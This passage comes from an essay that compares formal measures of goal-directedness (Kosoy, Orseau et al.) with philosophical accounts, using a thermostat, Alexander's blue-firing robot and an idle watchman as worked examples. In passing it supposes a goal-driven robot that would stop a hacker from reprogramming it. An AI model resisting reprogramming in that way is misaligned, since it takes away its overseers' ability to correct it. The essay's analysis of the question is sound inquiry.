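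The complexity measure uses the logarithm of running time. A search through all strings of n bits takes about 2^n steps, and the base-2 logarithm of 2^n is n, so searching for an n-bit answer adds about as much to a policy's complexity as writing the answer into its program. Replacing stored knowledge with search, or the reverse, therefore doesn't avoid the added complexity.

The definition then reads as follows. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least s if there are a goal U and beliefs M such that every policy that serves U at least as well, given M, satisfies

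C(policy) ≥ C(U) + D(M) + s.

D(M) penalises beliefs according to how far they depart from a standard prior that favours simple worlds. The penalty is prohibitive for dogmatic beliefs, which rule out worlds that the prior allows. Kosoy writes g where we have written s, but g corresponds to the agency score A because the complexity of the goal has already been subtracted.

The new penalties barely change the thermostat's score. Suppose comparing a temperature with 20 takes a circuit of 64 gates, which adds log2 64 = 6 to the rule's 30 bits. Checking whether the room is inside the band takes two comparisons, say 128 gates, which adds 7 to the goal's 25 bits. With the other penalties set to zero and no penalty for beliefs, the score is at most 36 − 32 = 4, compared with 5 under plain description length.

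For chess, suppose that the rules and the condition for winning take 1,000 bits, the instruction to search everything takes another 20, and a circuit that recognises a win takes about 2^14 gates. The search has to cover roughly 10^45 positions, or about 2^150. Then C is 1,170 for the flawless player and 1,014 for the goal, so the gap is 156, compared with 20 under plain description length. This figure is an upper limit because the definition refers to every policy that does as well. If someone discovered a quick way to play perfect chess, the score of all perfect players would fall. The thermostat's score is not at risk of this, because its rule already has about the lowest C a rule can have.

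On the same assumptions, a strong but fallible program that examines 2^30 positions per move would have a gap of at most 36 bits. It would reach 36 only if no other program played as well with less search or less stored knowledge. Making the search a million times larger adds only 20 bits, so the scores of very capable systems grow slowly even when the criterion takes computation into account.

Kosoy later corrected her claim that a definition that doesn't penalize computation couldn't work. The obstacle arises when a computer can find the best policy, which no computer can do under the standard prior. That prior is a mixture of computable worlds, but the mixture is uncomputable. Her definition adds no penalty for beliefs equal to this prior, since D(M) is then zero. So "the best policy for U given the standard prior" takes little more description than U, but it isn't a program, and programs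 that approximate it more closely may have to be longer and longer. She calls a policy perfectly goal-directed if, for some goal and beliefs with a finite penalty, no computable policy can match it, so any such policy is uncomputable.

This makes the definition work for open-ended worlds but not for chess, where a short program for flawless play exists. It doesn't help with the thermostat either, because the thermostat's 30-bit rule is itself a program that does as well as the thermostat. Kosoy takes a score near zero to mean little or no intelligence.

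The choice of threshold could have practical consequences. *The learning-theoretic agenda* proposes an AI that finds its user by looking for agents nearby. A footnote warns that one must set the threshold correctly and keep other agents out of the room, or risk an AI version of *The Fly*, the film in which a scientist's experiment merges him with an insect. With the numbers assumed here, a threshold of 10 would be enough to exclude the thermostat on the wall.

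### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the border between device and agent because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. One can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature falls below the setting, or as an agent that makes sure the temperature stays close to the setting. Their method turns this comparison into a probability.

A device, in their sense, is a function that takes the history so far and gives the probability of each possible next output. Each device in the class has a prior weight. The class's probability for the observed behaviour is the average of the individual devices' probabilities for it, weighted by these priors.

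For the agent class, the method works out which actions are best at every step for each goal on a list. An agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know how error-prone the agent is, so the method averages the probability of the observed actions over all values of ε from 0 to 1, and then over all the goals. The two classes start with even odds, so the probability that the system is an agent is the agent class's probability for the observed actions divided by the sum of the two classes' probabilities.

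They tested this in a small simulated grid containing walls and four balloons of different colours. An experimenter steers a triangle through the grid, and they use the method to judge its path. The devices detect only which of six kinds of cell is in front of them and remember only which of four moves they made last. That makes 24 possible situations and 4^24, or almost 300 trillion, deterministic devices. The agents know the whole layout, and each wants to reach one of the balloons.

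The table shows the results for six paths. The middle columns show the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under each class, so a lower figure means a better prediction. We calculated the odds from the published figures.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Favoured description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, over 200 million to 1 |
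| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, over 30 million to 1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

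The clumsy route to the blue balloon is better evidence of agency than the direct route to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the detours.

For the path that changes direction, they allowed agents to switch goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. Without this allowance, the agent figure was 92.1 and the device description would have won easily. The result for this path therefore depends on a decision about what an agent may do. They used the allowance only for this path because, they said, it would have made little difference to the others.

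The method classifies the random path as a device with a probability of 92 per cent, but this means little. A fair four-way lottery would give any path of 100 steps a figure of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than the figure for either class. The method assumes that every system is a device or an agent, so it favours one explanation even when both are useless.

Of the six paths, the one along the walls is most like a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues remark that one may be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but that it seems to lose its agency once one notices the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The agent class in this experiment contained only the four balloon goals, so the goal of avoiding walls was never compared with the rule. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when both a short rule and a short goal are available, as they are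 for a thermostat.

Their formulas are simple enough to apply to our thermostat. We assume that the devices detect only whether the room is below 20. A device class of this kind gives a probability of 1/(k + 1) to a run of k identical responses in one situation. In an hour with 30 readings below 20 and 30 above, it gives the thermostat's behaviour a probability of 1/31 × 1/31 = 1/961. We also assume that the agents have 16 possible target temperatures, all equally likely. An agent that makes the best choice at all 60 readings gets a probability of 1/61, so the agent class gives the thermostat's behaviour a probability of 1/16 × 1/61 = 1/976. The probability that the thermostat is an agent is therefore 49.6 per cent.

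This result is a coincidence of the numbers chosen and does not confirm the knife edge. The probability of agency is 26 per cent after 20 minutes and 96 per cent after a day. It rises because the device class allows a separate error rate for each side of 20 degrees, while the agent class has one error rate for everything, and the penalty for the extra flexibility grows as the perfect record gets longer. Goals have nothing to do with the rise. If the devices also share a single error rate, there are only four rules to consider (always on, always off, on when below 20, on when above). The device class then assigns the hour's record a probability of 1/4 × 1/61, and the device description is ahead by 4 to 1 however long we watch.

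Orseau and colleagues also propose a general version without hand-picked lists, in which every computable device and every goal has a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. With the lengths assumed above, the weights are 2^(−30) for the thermostat's rule and 2^(−25) for its goal, so the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the agent description. As with the rock, the odds don't change with time. But the 25 bits don't include the agent's knowledge of the room. To choose the right setting, an agent has to believe that the heater warms the room and that the room otherwise cools. If we add 5 bits for these beliefs, the odds are even.

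The general version faces a form of Kosoy's obstacle. One possible device is a program that takes a goal and works out the best actions. Anything described as an agent can therefore also be described as a device, with a description longer only by the length of this program, so the odds in favour of agency cannot exceed a fixed limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest a remedy like Kosoy's, a prior that also penalises devices for the time they take to compute their outputs. But this prior does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. The thermostat's goal then has a weight of 2^(−50), against 2^(−30) for a rule that takes hardly any time to compute, so the odds are about a million to 1 that the thermostat is a device.

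So the probability that a given thermostat is an agent can be almost anything from 0 to 1, depending on details that would hardly affect the result for a more capable system. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that suggests moves in the Go program AlphaGo. The network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of Go" takes one line. The researchers say it would be informative to compare their method's results with people's judgments, but they haven't done so.

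A common reason for denying that thermostats are agents is that they merely react. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* makes this argument, and contrasts thermostats with animals and learning systems, whose internal dynamics let them evaluate alternative possibilities. Without its search, AlphaGo's network also merely reacts, so someone who thinks that agency requires weighing alternatives would have to class it with the thermostat. A criterion based on description length distinguishes the two by comparing the length of each system's list of reactions with the length of a description of its goal.

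### One mechanism, many circumstances

When two descriptions fit a system equally well, one can accept both. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) belongs to a programme that studies what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and it leaves open whether a "true" agent must meet further conditions. On this approach, it is worth knowing in what sense even a thermostat behaves like an agent, and there is no need to decide whether it truly is one.

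In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett considers this too permissive. His example is a thermostat that does what it can to keep a room close to 68°F. All of the same behaviour can be described without mentioning a goal or a belief, by saying that the switch closes whenever the thermostat's temperature falls to 66°F and opens whenever it rises to 70°F. Bennett holds that when a single mechanical account covers the same behaviour as a single account in terms of goals, the mechanical account should prevail and the other is false.

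His reason is that explanations in terms of chemistry or physics are broader and deeper, so talk of beliefs and desires needs a justification. It is justified when it groups facts that no single mechanical account could. An animal in search of food runs, digs, climbs, swims or keeps still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. These cases involve different muscles and stimuli, and share only the fact that the animal has evidence that the movement will get it food. "It will go after that rabbit somehow" is a useful prediction that we couldn't make from any one mechanism.

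Bennett calls this the unity condition and regards it as a matter of degree. Ascribing a goal is fully justified if thousands of mechanisms serve it, and permissible but not very good in many intermediate cases. He tests the condition on a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. One might suppose that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks that this is the way to get it. If one simple mechanism turned out to link the fly's position to the tongue's movement, he expects that thoughtful people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!"

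Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still be trying to catch them. Bennett replied that whether it is trying depends on its inputs. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that it is pursuing a goal. If it makes that movement in response to many different clues, no single mechanical rule covers its behaviour, so it meets the condition.

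The unity condition resembles the formal criteria. Thousands of mechanisms take longer to describe than one, so a system that meets Bennett's condition will usually have a policy that takes much longer to describe than its goal. They differ on the flawless chess program, which has a short description and so gets almost no agency under plain description length. For Bennett, a mechanical account has to group the inputs by how they strike the senses and the outputs by how the body moves. Winning moves share no such feature, so the program would seem to qualify, as it does once Kosoy adds a penalty for computation. Bennett also has a rule for ties, which the formulas lack. When the goal and the mechanism are equally good descriptions, Bennett always chooses the mechanism, while the formulas' verdict depends on a few bits that vary with the programming language.

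A tradition that began with engineers and biologists in the 1940s reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Teleology*, a survey and defence of goals in nature published in 2024, Tugby writes that the thermostats in his home are arguably goal-directed systems, like himself and his snake plants. The tradition he discusses, which includes Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, defines goal-directed behaviour as plastic and persistent. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances along the way. Nagel's test is whether, when a change would by itself take the system out of its goal state, other parts of the system adjust to keep it there or bring it back. A thermostat passes this test because it turns on the heater when a draught would otherwise cool the room.

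Taken alone, this definition also admits a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom after every push. Nagel excluded the marble by requiring that the parts making the adjustment can vary independently. A heater's output is physically independent of a thermometer's reading until someone connects them, but the laws of motion alone fix both forces on the marble. Others required negative feedback, in which a system's output returns as an input that restrains the system. The thermostat meets both conditions and the marble meets neither. Tugby suggests that one might equally well count the marble as goal-directed to a very small degree, since plasticity and persistence come in degrees.

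Tugby considers failure a more serious difficulty. Suppose that in a cold spell the heater runs constantly and the room still sinks to 15 degrees. The thermostat still seems to have the goal of 20 degrees, but its behaviour no longer leads there, and it would behave the same way if the target were 25. Some defenders of the tradition say that an inner representation determines which goal the system has, and for a thermostat they point to the position of the dial. Critics reply that a thermostat represents things only metaphorically. Other defenders appeal to what the system would have done in other circumstances. Tugby doubts that one can specify the right circumstances without already knowing the goal, and he prefers to treat goal-directedness as a real power of the system that can't be reduced to its behaviour.

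Kosoy's criterion uses the second solution, since a policy includes the responses to readings that never occurred. It also compares the thermostat with other policies, so the thermostat doesn't have to succeed. If the goal gives a higher score the closer the temperature stays to 20, then during an hour of that cold spell only a policy that leaves the heater on the whole time does as well as the thermostat, so g is still 60 under the even baseline. (If leaving the band counts as failure, every policy fails equally and g is 0.) A target of 25 gives the same g for that hour, but the two targets give different values of g once the beliefs include milder weather.

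Nagel holds that the wider the range of disturbances a system can compensate for, the more strongly it is directed towards its goal. The even baseline measures something similar when the observer is unsure of the weather, which is how the thermostat's score could pass a million in 20 minutes. Under the simplicity-weighted baseline, handling more circumstances doesn't raise the score if one short rule covers them all, which fits Bennett's view. Both sides accept that a thermostat copes with many kinds of weather by a single mechanism.

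*Discovering Agents* offers a compromise by counting the thermostat as an agent only in combination with the process that created it. On its own, the finished thermostat fails the paper's test of adaptation, as the rock in the pipe does, because it would keep following its old rule if someone changed how the heater works. Its designers would probably have built it differently had they known of the change, so the combination passes. Likewise, a policy that an AI has learned by trial and error and that no longer changes counts as an agent only in combination with its training. Kenton and his co-authors conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them. This fits the way people talk about thermostats, since they usually attribute the wish for a room at 20 degrees to the person who set the dial.

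## A robot that fires at anything blue

The thermostat's two possible goals, one about the room and one about the switch, fitted its behaviour equally well at every reading, so only the lengths of their descriptions could separate them. A thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander puts a device almost as simple in situations where the corresponding goals would require different behaviour.

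The robot in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) has a camera and a laser mounted on a turret. It moves forward a set distance, sweeps the camera round and measures how blue the image is. If the blueness passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the blue part of the scene, and moves on. Someone who watched it destroy one blue object after another would conclude that it exists to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

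Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. Destroying the projector would remove the blue, but the robot ignores it and fires through the hologram, and does so again on every later visit. Next he covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to stop whoever fits the lens, and from then on it fires at yellow things. It would behave the same way if it also housed a human-level intelligence that could watch but not control it. Even if that intelligence learned exactly how holograms work, the laser would keep firing at them.

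Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If the US Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms, the goal was the department's, not the robot's. He rejects more careful statements of the robot's goal, such as minimising whatever its current visual system represents as blue except in the case of holograms, as overfitting a curve.

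### Fifty rooms

Alexander gives no numbers, so we suppose that the robot goes through 50 rooms and fires one shot in each. An ordinary room holds a blue object and a grey one, in no regular order, so the robot makes 50 two-way choices. The goal "reduce the amount of blue" counts the blue things the robot gets rid of, and we assume it takes 15 bits to describe. The goal "fire at what looks blue", which we call the reflex goal, counts the shots at things that register as blue on the camera, and we assume it takes 18 bits.

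In 50 ordinary rooms the robot does perfectly by both standards. Under the even baseline a random policy matches it with probability 2^(−50), so both goals have a g of 50, and A is 35 for reducing blue and 32 for the reflex goal. Reducing blue wins by 8 to 1 because its description is shorter. But it isn't obvious which description should be shorter. "Looks blue" refers only to the robot's own input, which the boundary already supplies, whereas "the amount of blue" needs some account of what makes a thing in the world blue. If the lengths were swapped, the reflex goal would win even in these ordinary rooms.

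Now let 5 of the 50 rooms contain a hologram and its projector instead of two ordinary objects. The robot fires at all five holograms, so it still has a perfect record on the reflex goal. For reducing blue, it makes the right choice only 45 times out of 50. The number of ways to make at most five mistakes in 50 choices is

1 + 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 + 230,300 + 2,118,760 = 2,369,936,

or about 2^21.2. The chance that a random policy does at least as well as the robot is therefore 2^(21.2 − 50), and g falls to 28.8.

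| Goal | K(U) | A, 50 ordinary rooms | A, 45 ordinary rooms and 5 with holograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the amount of blue | 15 | 35 | 13.8 |
| Fire at what looks blue | 18 | 32 | 32 |
| Reduce what looks blue, holograms excepted | 40 | 10 | 5 |

The reflex goal is now ahead by about 300,000 to 1. It would lose only if it took over 21 bits more to state than the goal of reducing blue. The third goal is the elaborate one that Alexander rejects, with an assumed length of 40 bits, and the criterion marks it down for much the same reason as he does. (Its g is 45 in the last column, because it is indifferent to what happens in hologram rooms.)

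A single hologram would have changed the order, since one mistake in 50 lowers g from 50 to 44.3. Ten mistakes lower it to 16.4, and 25 lower it to 0.8. A mistake lowers g much more than a choice that makes no difference. If the projectors were out of the laser's reach, nothing the robot did in those five rooms could reduce the amount of blue, so g would be 45.

### Which rooms count

The robot is the same in both columns of the table. The criterion averages its performance over the situations an observer considers possible, so an observer who rules out holograms ascribes a different goal to the robot than one who allows for them.

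The reflex goal wins even if holograms are rare. Suppose that the robot visits only one room, drawn at random from 50 kinds, and that its policy fixes what it would do in each kind. Five kinds contain holograms, and each of these is a million times less likely than an ordinary kind. A policy that goes wrong in an ordinary room can't make up for it by handling holograms well, so the policies that reduce blue at least as well as the robot's are those that are right in all 45 ordinary kinds. They may do anything with holograms, because the robot already does the worst possible thing there. So g is 45 for reducing blue and still 50 for the reflex goal. This five-bit gap outweighs the three-bit difference in length, so the reflex goal wins by 4 to 1.

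If holograms are strictly impossible, both goals have a g of 45 and reducing blue is again favoured by 8 to 1. The verdict therefore depends on whether holograms can occur at all, even with negligible probability, because g depends on how many policies do at least as well as the system, not on how much better they do. Each further kind of trick room, however unlikely, adds one bit to the reflex goal's g and nothing to that of reducing blue. This seems to me a weakness of the measure, since an imaginative observer could invent trick rooms for almost any system.

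The inverting lens has an even larger effect than the holograms. Suppose the lens stays on in all 50 rooms, each of which holds a blue object and a yellow one. The robot fires at the yellow object every time, so every policy reduces blue at least as well as it does, and g is 0. "Reduce the amount of yellow" has a g of 50 and, at 15 bits, beats the reflex goal. An observer who had only seen the robot with the lens on would call it a yellow-minimiser. If the lens is on in half of the rooms, the robot's choices fit each colour goal in 25 rooms, so each has a g of 0.8, while the reflex goal still has a g of 50.

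In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), Stuart Armstrong imagines a surgical robot that learned from rewards for blasting blue things, where the blue is a dye that marks cancer cells. Destroying blue cells, destroying cancer cells and destroying dye would be the same goal if the dye were accurate. The goals differ because some healthy cells are blue, some cancer cells aren't, and some of the dye floats free. Armstrong would like the robot to notice this, act cautiously while several goals remain plausible, and ask its programmers which one they meant.

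He also suggests that a robot with such a training history would seem to be a badly designed minimiser of blue after all. Kosoy's formula can't take the training history into account, because it depends only on what the robot would do.

### Other goals for the robot

Many readers of Alexander's essay thought the robot did have a goal. A commenter named Richard compared the argument to saying that something made of atoms can't really have a goal. He defended perceptual control theory, which explains behaviour in terms of control systems that hold some quantity near a target. In the robot's case, he said, the quantity is the number of blue objects, the target is zero, and firing the laser reduces the difference. The robot would fail to reach the target if its laser couldn't harm some blue objects, but it would still be a control system.

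The calculation partly supports him. Five rooms with indestructible blue objects would count only five bits against the goal of reducing blue, because no policy could have done better there. The holograms count 21 bits against it, because shooting the projector would have worked. Alexander replied that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects, and that the two descriptions predict different behaviour. A robot that had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, since otherwise more terrorists would survive, but the blue-firing robot would let the hacker go ahead.

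Another suggestion was that the robot minimises its own perception of blue, which would at least explain its behaviour with the lens on. Alexander answered that a robot with this goal would fire once, at its own camera, and then stay still until someone turned it off. We can quantify his answer by returning to the ordinary rooms and making the camera a third possible target in each. A third of random policies shoot the camera in the first room and never see blue again. The robot sees some blue in all 50 rooms, so these policies do better at this goal, and g for "see as little blue as possible" is at most log2 3 ≈ 1.6. A commenter objected that a system need not pursue its goal efficiently. That may be so, but if the robot pursues this goal so inefficiently, its behaviour is hardly any evidence that it has the goal.

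Wei Dai, another commenter, described a robot that behaves identically but chooses its actions by their expected results. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. If the observer is allowed to ascribe such beliefs, firing at a hologram is no longer a mistake given those beliefs, and g for reducing blue returns to 50. If the false belief adds 10 bits, A is 50 − 15 − 10 = 25. This is well above the 13.8 for a blue-minimiser with true beliefs, but below the 32 for the reflex goal.

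Testing in more rooms can't distinguish this mistaken minimiser from a robot that merely follows the reflex, because the two would fire the same shots everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove more generally, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour does not divide uniquely into a goal and a way of planning for it, however many environments we watch the agent in. So the hologram is a lucky case in which a new situation lets an observer distinguish two goals, provided the observer holds the robot's beliefs fixed.

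One commenter proposed the reflex goal, in which the robot prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. Another replied that a blue-tinted mirror would make the robot shoot itself, even though that would greatly reduce its ability to shoot in future. If the mirror is in the first of the 50 rooms and the shot destroys the robot, it fires at only one blue-looking thing. Almost every random policy does at least as well, so g is about 0. To account for this behaviour, the goal has to be that the robot obeys its rule at every moment, regardless of what happens afterwards. By the end of the exchange, one participant was inclined to agree that goals couldn't describe the robot's behaviour.

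### The goal that repeats the rule

Restated this way, the reflex goal is degenerate, like the thermostat's goal of switching on exactly when the room is below 20. It would still score 982 after 1,000 rooms under the even baseline.

Under the simplicity-weighted baseline, the length of the robot's rule again limits g. If the policy "fire at whichever object looks blue" takes 16 bits, A is at most about 16 − 18 = −2 for the reflex goal, 1 for the goal of reducing blue, and −24 for the elaborate goal with an exception for holograms.

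Holograms make little difference under the simplicity-weighted baseline. Under the even baseline, they lower g for the goal of reducing blue by 21 bits, because over two million sequences of choices did at least as well as the robot's. Most of those sequences have almost no weight in the simplicity-weighted baseline, since a program for one of them has to contain something like the robot's rule and a list of departures from it. So g probably drops by only a bit or so, and reducing blue may well stay slightly ahead of the reflex goal because it is shorter. We can use this baseline to see that the robot isn't much of an agent, but it is a poor way to decide which of the two goals fits the robot better.

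On the main question, the criterion supports Alexander's conclusion that the robot has no goal worth speaking of, but for a different reason. He relies on how the robot responds to holograms and lenses, and in a sequel, *To What Degree Do We Have Goals* (2011), he adopts a test he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky: whether a thing steers the universe to a particular place across changes of context. The robot would fail the criterion even if it were observed only in ordinary rooms, because its rule is so short.

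The two approaches should usually also agree about more capable robots. A robot that shot projectors, took lenses off its camera and guarded its own program would need a much longer program to pursue the same 15-bit goal. If no program under 200 bits did as well in a world full of such obstacles, the limit on the robot's score would be about 185.

The human-level intelligence inside Alexander's robot can change the robot's score, depending on which outputs we count. A commenter called the example misleading because it seems natural to describe the robot as a rather stupid blue-minimiser only as long as the intelligence can't communicate. If we count only the laser as an output, the intelligence adds nothing to the policy and the score stays near zero. If the robot has a loudspeaker and we count speech too, the policy includes everything the intelligence would say in any conversation. Describing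 that policy could take millions of bits, and some goal concerning what the intelligence says might score very high, even while the laser kept firing at holograms.

The clearest disagreement is over the computer opponent in the strategy game Civilization IV. In *To What Degree Do We Have Goals*, Alexander imagines that its code is thousands or millions of lines long. He couldn't work out its next move from the code, but by treating it as an agent that wants to win, he can predict that it will attack an undefended city on its border, or build pikemen against an army with too many mounted units. He nevertheless classes it as a behaviour-executor, like the robot. The simplicity-weighted criterion sharply separates the two. If the opponent's code takes a million bits, no shorter program plays as well, and the rules and the condition for winning take 50,000 bits, its score could approach 950,000.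 Alexander uses the example to explain why people ascribe goals to things that have none, whereas Kosoy, like Dennett, thinks the ascription is justified because the goal makes the opponent so much easier to predict.

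## An agent that does nothing

An idle agent, unlike a rock, could have acted. For example, a night watchman who sits motionless in a chair until morning may not care what happens, may value sitting still for its own sake, or may be trying not to wake someone asleep in the room. His behavior fits all three explanations.

### Three explanations of idleness

Suppose the watchman has ten possible actions at each of 50 steps and picks "do nothing" every time. Under the even baseline, a random policy does nothing at all 50 steps with probability 10^(−50), or about 2^(−166). So g is about 166 for any goal served only by doing nothing at every step.

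If the agent values all outcomes equally, g is 0, because the formula in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* counts policies that tie with the agent's own, and here every policy ties. If the formula counted only policies that do strictly better, the probability of picking one at random would be 0 and g would be infinite, so indifference would be the best explanation of any behavior.

For the goal of not waking the sleeper, g depends on how many of the ten actions are silent. If every movement makes the floor creak, only inaction serves the goal. If two of the other nine actions are also silent, such as turning a page and looking out of the window, a random policy makes no noise with probability (3/10)^50 and g falls to 86.8. If only one of the ten actions makes noise, g is 7.6. We assume that this goal takes 25 bits to describe, that the goal "do nothing" takes 10, and that the policy of always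 doing nothing takes 8.

| Goal | K(U) | A, even baseline | Highest possible A, simplicity-weighted baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything will do | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 156.1 | about −2 |
| Don't wake the sleeper, if only inaction is silent | 25 | 141.1 | about −17 |
| Don't wake the sleeper, if three actions are silent | 25 | 61.8 | about −17 |

Among goals that fit equally well, the criterion favors the one with the shortest description, so it favors "do nothing" over "keep the room silent" by 2^15, or about 33,000 to 1. Most people who saw a man sitting motionless beside a bed would instead assume he was trying not to wake the person sleeping in it. They know that few people want stillness for its own sake, and they expect him to get up once the bed is empty.

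The criterion can use that expectation. If we add 50 steps in which the bed is empty and the watchman walks about, he is idle in 50 steps out of 100. A random policy is idle at least that often with a probability of about 2^(−77), so the goal of being idle as often as possible has a g of 77 and an A of 67. What he does beside an empty bed doesn't affect the goal about the sleeper, which keeps its value of 141 and easily scores higher.

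The even baseline, though, gives a watchman who never gets up a score of 156, more than four times the thermostat's score after an hour. With a thousand possible actions per step instead of ten, g would be 498. By this measure, then, a system that does nothing counts as more of an agent the more actions it has available.

Attributing purpose to inaction isn't always absurd. A hunger striker who refuses every meal shows a great deal of purpose. We see it because we know that hungry people normally eat, but the even baseline doesn't include that fact. Measured against it, eating every meal would show just as much purpose. A baseline built from ordinary human habits would make the hunger strike remarkable and the quiet night in a chair unremarkable, which seems to me closer to how people judge inaction.

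Under the simplicity-weighted baseline, g is at most about 8 for every goal, as it was for the rock, so no explanation in the table scores above zero. This seems right for the watchman who never moves no matter what happens.

A more useful watchman might spend the same quiet night in the same chair. He would wake the sleeper for a fire but not for a cat, and he can tell a burglar from the landlord. His policy includes these responses even if nothing happens. If the policy takes 300 bits to describe, no shorter program guards the room as well, and the goal of keeping the sleeper safe and undisturbed takes 40 bits, then his score is at most 260. The difference between 260 and −2 comes entirely from how he would have responded to events that did not occur that night, so an observer who only watches cannot detect it.

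### Short descriptions as a sign of goals

Under the simplicity-weighted baseline, a policy needs a long description to score high. A proposal from AI Safety Camp, a programme for small research teams, appears to recommend the opposite. In *Goals and short descriptions*, Michele Campolo (2020) argues that policies with a goal are the ones with short descriptions. The post belongs to a series by a group of four, but each post represents its author's ideas more than a consensus, according to adamShimi (2020) in *Toying With Goal-Directedness*.

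Campolo starts from lookup tables, which list an action for every observation the system might receive. Most such tables have no pattern, so describing one takes about one entry per observation. An agent trained to leave a maze, by contrast, can have a short reward rule, with a small penalty on every square and a 1 at the exit. The same rule works for a larger maze, whereas the table would need a new entry for every new square. For Campolo, saying that the agent wants to get out of mazes is a compressed description of what it does in all of them.

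Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, found this reasonable as one aspect of goal-directedness but not as a sufficient condition. He objected that a policy that always chooses action A has an extremely short description, but he wouldn't call it goal-directed.

Our watchman follows such a policy. A table of his 50 choices takes 166 bits and his rule takes 8, so the short description saves 158 bits. He scored almost the same under the even baseline, 156 bits, and for the same reason. When a system is compared with random behaviour, any regularity raises its score.

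Another problem with measuring shortness relative to a table is that every system that exists then has a short policy, including a robot that twitches at random. If a system receives one of two signals at each of 300 steps, the table must cover about 2^300 situations, or 10^90. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody can build a machine that stores a patternless table of that size.

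Campolo notes in an appendix that Kosoy uses description length in a different but compatible way. Campolo compares the policy with the table, and Kosoy compares it with the goal. In a maze of 10,000 squares with four directions of movement, a table takes 20,000 bits. If "reach the exit" takes 20 bits and an instruction to search for the shortest path takes another 15, the policy takes 35 bits, which is far shorter than the table but 15 bits longer than the goal. The watchman's policy is also shorter than his table, but it is 2 bits shorter than the goal "do nothing". Requiring a policy to be short compared with its table and long compared with its goal would therefore keep the maze agent and exclude the watchman, though only 17 bits separate the two on Kosoy's comparison. Counting computation as well as length would widen that gap, because the maze agent has to search for a path, while doing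 nothing requires no search.

Campolo replied to Shah that the group had discussed his example more than once and agreed with him. An agent that always chooses A isn't goal-directed, he said, mainly because it does nothing to make sure it can still perform A if something goes wrong. One could still call A its goal, but the agent is bad at pursuing it, and Campolo suggested calling what it lacks "robustness".

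Kosoy's formula can express this reply. Suppose that unless the watchman bolts the door at step 1, a caretaker comes in at step 2 and makes him move furniture for the remaining 49 steps. If he wanted to be idle for as long as possible, he would bolt the door, which is one of his ten actions. Instead he sits still and gets one idle step out of 50. A tenth of random policies sit still at step 1 and do equally well. Another tenth bolt the door, and nearly all of those get at least one idle step. So about one policy in five does at least as well as his, g is 2.3, and A for the goal of being idle is −7.7 even under the even baseline.

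Another participant in the discussion thought the problem might be locality. The policy's goal concerns only which action the agent outputs, whereas we normally think of goals as being about the world. Campolo found the distinction useful but didn't want to require every goal to be about the world, and the formula doesn't require it either. The watchman can have a goal about his own output, such as choosing "do nothing" whenever he has a choice, and he doesn't fail at it if a caretaker takes his choices away. Only the simplicity-weighted baseline keeps the score for such a goal low.

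### Idleness out of fear

A man stands motionless in a field because he believes it is mined. People would say he wants to stay alive, whether or not there are any mines. Like the watchman, he has ten actions and 50 steps, and we assume that "stay alive" takes 15 bits. If the mines are real, only inaction serves the goal, so g is 166 and A is 151 under the even baseline. If there are no mines and the observer applies her own true beliefs, every policy keeps him alive, so g is 0 and A is −15. To explain his behavior properly, she has to attribute to him the belief that the field is mined.

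But an observer who may ascribe any belief without penalty can explain all idleness this way, just as they can explain the curtain's movements by ascribing a fear of catastrophe to it. Kosoy raised an extreme case when she compared her 2020 definition with an older measure of intelligence. That measure's ideal reward maximiser, AIXI, could not run on any computer. Its beliefs depend on the choice of universal machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure how simple each possible world is. She remarked that some choices make AIXI really stupid. It may take the same action for ever, for fear that any other action leads to a hell it can't escape.

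Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that such machines exist. They call the resulting beliefs a "dogmatic prior", and one can construct such a prior for any policy a computer can run. Here the policy is to do nothing, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

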